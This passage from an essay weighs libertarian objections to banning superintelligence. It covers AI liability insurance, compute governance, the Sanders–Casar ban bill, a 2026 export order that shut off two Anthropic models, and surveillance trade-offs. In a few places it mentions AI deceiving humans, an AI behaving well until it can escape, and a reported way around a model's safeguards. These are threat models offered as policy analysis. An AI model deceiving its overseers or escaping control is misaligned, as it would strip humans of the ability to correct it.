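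Weil's scheme works only if near misses are common. He calculates that if 1,000 of them occur for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If only 10 occur, the limit is 10 times that sum. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that one company can insure at most about $20 billion commercially. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could then cover a disaster costing $20 trillion. Covering the $2,000 trillion in the calculation above would take 100,000 near misses for each expected extinction.

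The most dangerous AIs might give no warning. Weil grants that a system that understood its situation could behave well until it had a chance to escape. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider falling back on approval before release, on the FDA's model. His proposal also depends on courts that can estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and on treaties that stop developers from avoiding judgments by moving abroad. Natural-rights libertarians may also object that a developer owing $320 million for $9 million of damage is paying mostly for harm that nobody suffered.

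*Foom Liability*, a reply to Hanson under the same title, recommends compulsory cover of $10 billion to $100 billion. Its guess is that this would provide only a tenth of the ideal incentive, which might be enough. An overconfident developer might ignore the chance of extinction and still have to pay an insurer who feared that its model would start a small war. The reply also gives a 55% chance that the requirement would become a leaky ban, because nobody could define which software needed a policy, and a 5% chance that it would become a permanent one, because insurers would refuse to sell. Compulsory insurance is itself a kind of prior restraint, because a developer who can't find an insurer is not allowed to build, even if it has harmed nobody.

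Dean Ball, who opposes a ban, concedes that liability has limits. In the debate that Shapira hosted, he said that companies should be free to release new technology unless they are reckless or grossly negligent, and that they would be liable for deaths and damage. His opponent, the physicist Max Tegmark, asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball agreed that liability does not help in that case. He added that if someone used an OpenAI model to create a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and still leave most of the loss unpaid. He called tail risks (unlikely but extreme outcomes) a classic case for public policy beyond liability.

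Ball did not accept that extinction was likely enough to plan for, because he had seen no persuasive account of how it would happen. He would have the courts deal with harms first, then turn the lessons into standards over a decade or more. Tegmark replied that this approach had worked for cars and fire, but that nobody would let shops sell hydrogen bombs and wait for the lawsuits. Judging by this exchange, Ball accepts much of premise 4 and bases his case on doubts about premise 3.

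### Liability law and insurance in 2026

American lawmakers are considering conflicting proposals on AI liability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The institute, which Tegmark co-founded, argues in its summary of the bill that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developers' laboratories, and that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller firms (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

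OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill that would limit liability. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill covers disasters that cause, for example, 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It would protect developers that published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly. A libertarian who offers liability as the alternative to regulation should oppose the bill, because it weakens the penalty that would have made regulation unnecessary.

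Other disputes concern smaller harms. National Law Review describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI turned photographs of her into sexual images. She is suing xAI under product liability law and has not named the users who asked for the images. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* mentions a Michigan bill that would let children and their guardians sue over chatbots capable of encouraging self-harm. A large company can afford to pay for injuries like these, so they don't test whether liability could deter a catastrophe.

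Insurers are becoming more cautious. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most cover for AI agents comes from older policies that never mention AI. Since January 2026, insurers in many American states have been able to add a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. A few firms sell policies written for AI, which pay up to $50 million, one two-hundredth of the $10 billion minimum in the reply to Hanson. If a state demanded $10 billion of cover now, probably only companies rich enough to insure themselves could comply.

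Trout and his colleagues think policies worth billions are possible by 2030, though Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the market's growth. For catastrophes, they suggest that AI companies insure one another and that the government cover losses beyond that, as it does for American nuclear power. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the industry covers the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Libertarians have reason to object, since taxpayers carry the largest risks. Trout wants the government to charge for its cover according to the danger. He accepts that for extinction the premium would really be a tax, which could pay for safety work. This resembles Soares's scheme, except that the government, rather than the people at risk, would collect the money.

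Stricter liability might also leave potential victims worse off. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this can happen if it raises the cost of insurance by more than the extra safety is worth. Ball (2025) recalls in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that by the 1980s uncertainty about American liability law had left vaccine makers, day-care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. But insurance is a poor substitute for liability because, as Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, it probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they do unless the law holds them liable.

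### Making the world harder to destroy

Vitalik Buterin offers a different answer to premise 4. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. He wants better air filters, faster vaccines and early detection to protect against engineered diseases, and software that programmers can prove free of certain faults to protect against hackers. He also favours tools that help the public check disputed claims, and local sources of power that keep working when the grid fails.

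Libertarians can support most defensive technology because it lets people protect themselves without stopping anyone else, but it is unclear who will pay for it. The Australian Treasury lecture treats extinction risk as a contest between dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and argues that markets build too few defences because the benefits spill over to rivals and strangers. Donors could fund some of what is missing, but some defences also need compulsion. Ball, for instance, favours requiring DNA manufacturers to check whether customers are ordering parts of a dangerous virus.

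Buterin does not rely on defence alone. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he wrote that superintelligence might be only about six years away, and that people would have to slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up the good kind. He would start with liability, including for people who use AI and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give those owners a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large-scale AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. The permission would apply to all the chips or none, so that nobody could exempt a favoured company. This form of compute governance would temporarily pause AI development, but it would also interrupt the use of existing models.

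Whether defence could be enough depends on how far ahead the attacker is. Filters and secure software block known kinds of attack, whoever is behind them, and would be worth having against terrorists even if superintelligence never arrived. But a superintelligence could look for a kind of attack nobody had prepared for, or persuade people to let it in. Defenders would have AIs too, which helps if many systems of similar ability exist, as Hanson expects, and at least some of them do what their owners want. The defenders' AIs would be too weak if one system pulled far ahead, and they couldn't be trusted if nobody could control any of these systems. In either case, a halt of a year or two would help only if researchers learned to control such systems before it ended.

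## Whether the power to stop AI would itself threaten liberty

Premise 5 holds that the state power needed to stop superintelligence would not threaten liberty more than superintelligence itself would. In 2026, American politicians gave libertarians two examples to debate: a bill to ban superintelligence and an order that led a company to switch off two of its models.

### Can lawmakers define the danger?

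Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. It would also immediately halt work on systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, roughly half of what GPT-4 probably took in 2023. The halt would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", as Sanders and Casar call it in an early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

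The sponsors have already changed their definition of superintelligence. The early summary covered any system that could match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes models already on sale. The bill itself, according to Stan, covers a system that beats people in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, an ability nobody can safely test for in a finished system.

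The bill therefore also forbids systems that show warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these "precursor" traits, including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. In November 2026 Del Schlangen attacked this part of the bill in Reason, a libertarian magazine. A precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six that the bill lists. Two of the six are the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. The sponsors' own press release said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw models that leading laboratories have already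 built. The bill's criminal penalties would also reach people who broke the law recklessly rather than on purpose.

Schlangen is right about the wording. Even Shapira's pause would not go that far. But the traits are not equally good warning signs. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs, and nobody fears it. People like Shapira expect AI to speed up AI research shortly before humans lose control, and it is already doing so. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. A bill that narrow would be easier to defend, although someone would still have to decide whether it covers a programming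 assistant that saves a researcher two hours a day.

Dean Ball doubts that any definition of superintelligence would work. In the debate with Max Tegmark that Shapira hosted, he imagined an AI that had solved every outstanding problem in mathematics, reasoned about law better than any human and was speeding up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it need not endanger anyone, but a ban using most definitions of superintelligence would cover it.

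Tegmark replied that safety standards don't need to define superintelligence. The law could list the harms that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, and require companies to show independent experts that their products won't cause them. He compared this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A law against medicines that cause babies to be born without arms would miss a drug that damaged their kidneys, but a requirement to run trials would catch both. Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. It harmed at least 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve it, which supports his case better than the figure he gave.

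He also cited nuclear reactors, saying their builders must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Shapira's 50% by 2050 is nearly 3% a year, almost 300 times that limit. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century would just meet it, so AI might pass on Robin Hanson's estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails, but they have no comparable method for an AI's goals, so a company's licence would depend on which experts the regulator believed.

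Ball answered that aircraft regulators ask for positive statements about parts, such as what metal is in a turbine blade, and that nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a technology with so many uses. He would regulate the uses of AI instead, much as inspectors check a restaurant that sells sandwiches but nobody regulates the restaurant's computers for helping to deliver the ham. He also predicted that a general AI regulator would not confine itself to preventing extinction, because professions and industries that stood to lose from AI would press it to add other requirements, such as that a model cause no job losses. Tegmark's proposal avoids the problem of definition by giving officials more discretion, which many libertarians fear more than a badly drafted statute.

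### Who would be allowed to do the research?

Ball also argued that a ban would create a monopoly. To find out whether superintelligence is safe, he said, researchers would have to build large parts of it and test them in confinement, because speculation can't answer the question. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do this, perhaps a global cartel run by governments, and that group would control the most powerful technology in the world.

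The best reply is to approve nobody, as Yudkowsky's moratorium would. Shapira thinks researchers could meanwhile make progress on neglected theory, such as what stable states a superintelligence might settle into. This reply works while the ban lasts, but Tegmark's organisation wants the ban lifted once there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. If Ball is right that theory alone can't produce a consensus, then either the ban is permanent or someone is allowed to build superintelligence first. The Sanders–Casar bill has a milder version of this problem, because it would let only chartered companies build advanced AI below the level of superintelligence.

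In 2025, Ball proposed private governance instead of a ban. Private bodies would set safety standards for frontier developers and check that the developers met them. The government would license these bodies and could withdraw the licence of any that did its job badly. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

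A classical liberal can like this scheme because several bodies could compete to find better standards, and because no official could forbid a model outright. But competition could also make the bodies lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave high ratings to bad securities. A developer that thought the danger imaginary could also stay out of the scheme and accept the risk of lawsuits, but nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. The scheme is therefore much better suited to the disasters Ball believes in than to the one Shapira believes in.

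### Capture and the charge of statism

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory about alcohol laws to AI. Yandle observed that two groups supported laws against selling alcohol. Baptists sincerely thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers made money when legal sellers had to close. Andreessen casts people who fear extinction as the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers, who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone can download. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, because they know what they want from the law and keep shaping it after the Baptists have stopped campaigning.

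His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, lists statism among the enemies of progress and names the founder of e/acc as one of its patron saints. The charge is that people who fear AI would, like central planners before them, let officials decide which discoveries the rest of us may have.

Some evidence from 2026 fits Andreessen's theory. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were at odds with President Trump because they wanted more government oversight. A charter system would suit companies that could afford the lawyers. Katherine Mangu-Ward, the editor of Reason, makes a related point against a different Sanders plan, which would take half the shares of the largest AI companies for a public fund. In the 2010s many people wanted to regulate Facebook as a public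 utility. Then the share of American teenagers who used it fell from 71% to 32% in about eight years, without government intervention. She thinks regulation might have made Facebook's dominance permanent.

Other evidence doesn't fit. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, which would stop much of their employers' most valuable work, and they have no obvious way to profit from it. A pause could either help or hurt today's leading companies, because it would protect them from any better model but also deprive them of the growth their investors have paid for. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he too has money at stake in the rules.

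The theory is about who benefits from a law and doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Bootleggers would have grown rich under Prohibition whether or not alcohol ruined families. But the theory does give libertarians good reason to prefer a simple halt to a licensing system, since companies can shape a licensing system and a halt leaves officials few favours to grant.

Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who did most to popularise permissionless innovation, objects to the whole approach. He argues that if governments base policy on worst-case scenarios, the best cases never happen because nobody gets to try them. But he allows exceptions for harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Extinction is irreversible and catastrophic, so his disagreement with Shapira is mostly about whether it is immediate, which belongs to premise 3. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute,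 a libertarian think tank, also favours limited regulation. She argues that existing law already covers many of the harms people blame on AI, and that new rules should address particular harmful uses. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), Reason magazine's critique of the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disputes the threat itself.

### The order against Claude Fable

On 12 June 2026 the US government used the kind of power libertarians worry about. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) describes an export control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the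 restrictions on 30 June after a review of national security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

The legal basis was export control, which governments normally use to keep sensitive technology from going abroad. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export, so a measure about foreigners can have large effects inside the United States. In this case, Americans lost the use of the models for 18 days, although the order was not aimed at them.

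Four days after the order, Shapira said the government had acted "like a clown show" and from bad motives. By his account, officials kept changing their reasons. They said someone had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards, which Anthropic called nothing special, and that the company's chief executive had been unresponsive, which Anthropic denied. Shapira was still pleased, because nobody could now say a government couldn't stop an AI company. His host, Prakash Narayanan, saw "a little bit of a small tyranny" and thought such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful.

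The episode is a weaker precedent for an AI pause than Shapira suggests. The directive restricted the use of two finished models and, as reported, did not forbid Anthropic to train a stronger one, whereas Shapira wants roughly the reverse. The directive was also brief, and Anthropic had good reason to cooperate because it wanted its product back. An indefinite halt would give companies years to sue, lobby or move abroad.

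The episode supports both sides of the argument about abuse. Narayanan's worry is well founded, since officials used a vague power, for shifting reasons, to take a product away from people who had done nothing wrong. But they did this without any law about superintelligence. Even if libertarians voted down every AI bill, the government could still switch off a model by directive. A statute might restrain officials if it specified when they could act, what evidence they needed and how their decisions could be appealed. It would also have to limit the powers they already have, however, and the Sanders–Casar bill would mainly add new ones.

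### Surveillance and world government

A national ban would not stop a developer in another country. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a former extropian, asks what it would take to stop a dangerous technology everywhere. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but physics might have allowed people to make them from sand in a kitchen. In that case, a few murderous people in each country could have ended civilisation.

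Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point invent something that makes its devastation almost certain, unless it first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is ours, states can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and people have very varied motives. To leave it, humanity might need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a tag that everyone wears round the neck, whose cameras and microphones transmit to monitoring stations. He doesn't conclude that anyone should build this system, since it could itself bring about permanent tyranny.

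The investor Peter Thiel, long associated with libertarianism, told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that people's default answer to every great danger is one-world government, and that for AI this would mean controlling all the computers and logging every keystroke. He puts the warning in religious terms, describing an Antichrist who takes power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces and intelligence agencies. President Trump expressed a secular version of the same fear the week the Sanders–Casar bill appeared, when, Roll Call reports, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His own administration had acted against Fable three months earlier.

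Supporters of compute governance reply that they would monitor data centres rather than people. Bostrom's tags make sense for a weapon that anyone could make in a kitchen, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories that depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Governments could register each chip when it was sold, require data centres to report large training runs, and send inspectors. Someone who used a chatbot or wrote software at home would not be inspected. International inspectors already visit nuclear plants in many countries, and this has not required a world government, although inspections did not stop North Korea from building a bomb.

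The 10^25 operations in the Sanders–Casar bill give an idea of the scale. An H100, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, can in practice do about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. A run of that size would therefore keep 3,200 of them busy for 90 days and cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. But training gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a developer could match the same model with far less equipment:

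| Years later | Operations needed | H100s running for 90 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3,200 | $14 million |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 400 | $1.7 million |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 50 | $220,000 |
| 6 | 2 × 10^22 | 6 | $27,000 |

The estimate is uncertain, and a halt might slow the trend, since researchers would have fewer large runs to learn from. The most dangerous system would also probably first appear in one of the largest runs, which inspectors could still find. But Yudkowsky's plan allows for the trend. In a passage Shapira reads out in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Yudkowsky proposes tracking every GPU sold (the type of chip used for AI) and repeatedly lowering the legal ceiling as training becomes more efficient. In the table's sixth year, the ceiling would have to cover equipment that fits in a cupboard. The reply to Thiel therefore holds for some years.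 After that it weakens unless researchers have learned to make superintelligence safe, because inspectors would have to look in more and more places and the arrangement would come to resemble Bostrom's.

Yudkowsky also wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium. John Alioto, an AI engineer who debated Shapira about this passage, objected that it makes no exception for countries that never signed. He argued that if Russia ran too many chips under the Kremlin, the treaty's members would bomb the Kremlin, and he pointed out that people work in data centres. Shapira answered that any strictly enforced treaty works this way.

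His answer works for a state that signed and then cheated. A state that never signed has broken no promise, so a natural-rights libertarian could justify the strike only as self-defence. That justification depends on premise 2 and would be just as valid without a treaty. The technicians on the night shift would still be innocent. States have already done something similar without a world government. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack. An attack on a country with nuclear weapons could kill vastly more people, perhaps to stop a model that would have been harmless.

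A consequentialist libertarian has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of tyranny. The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government would be more likely than separate states to become a lasting tyranny, because there would be no free rival states where its subjects could see people living better. Suppose a treaty halved the risk of extinction but added five percentage points to the risk of permanent world tyranny, and suppose the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of extinction is Shapira's 50%, the treaty removes 25 points of risk and is well worth having. If it is 1%, the treaty removes half a point and adds ten times as much. The break-even point is 10%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much premise 5 depends on premise 3 for anyone who reasons this way.

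### What AI might do to limited government anyway

The comparison so far assumes that limited government survives if the state leaves AI alone. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball is also a fellow, argues in *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that it may not. He asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly owns glasses that see through walls. People could get used to being seen, line their houses with a material that blocks the glasses, or have the state confiscate every pair. The old way of life would be gone whichever they chose.

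Hammond thinks AI will have this effect on government because many institutions work only while certain things are expensive. A court can hear every case because most people can't afford to sue. If an AI can write a competent lawsuit for a few pence, the court may face a thousand times as many. The same applies to tax appeals and objections to new buildings. Citizens and companies would gain these abilities faster than agencies could respond, and people might turn to private security, private courts and gated communities. An anarchist like Rothbard might welcome this, but it would be a serious loss for someone who wants a minimal state, because the courts and police are the parts of government they want to keep.

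The state could also use AI to strengthen itself. Hammond borrows an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty exists in a narrow corridor between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong for society to restrain. AI could make a state either too weak or too strong. China shows what the second might look like, with cameras and software that let officials watch far more people than human agents could. Hammond thinks that to stay in the corridor, governments will have to adopt AI quickly and rebuild their agencies around it.

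This forecast may be wrong about speed, since courts can raise their fees and judges can use AI too. It also doesn't show that anyone should ban superintelligence, because the problems Hammond describes come mainly from the wide use of ordinary models. Shapira's pause would leave those models in use, so overloaded courts and automated surveillance could arrive even if nobody built anything stronger.
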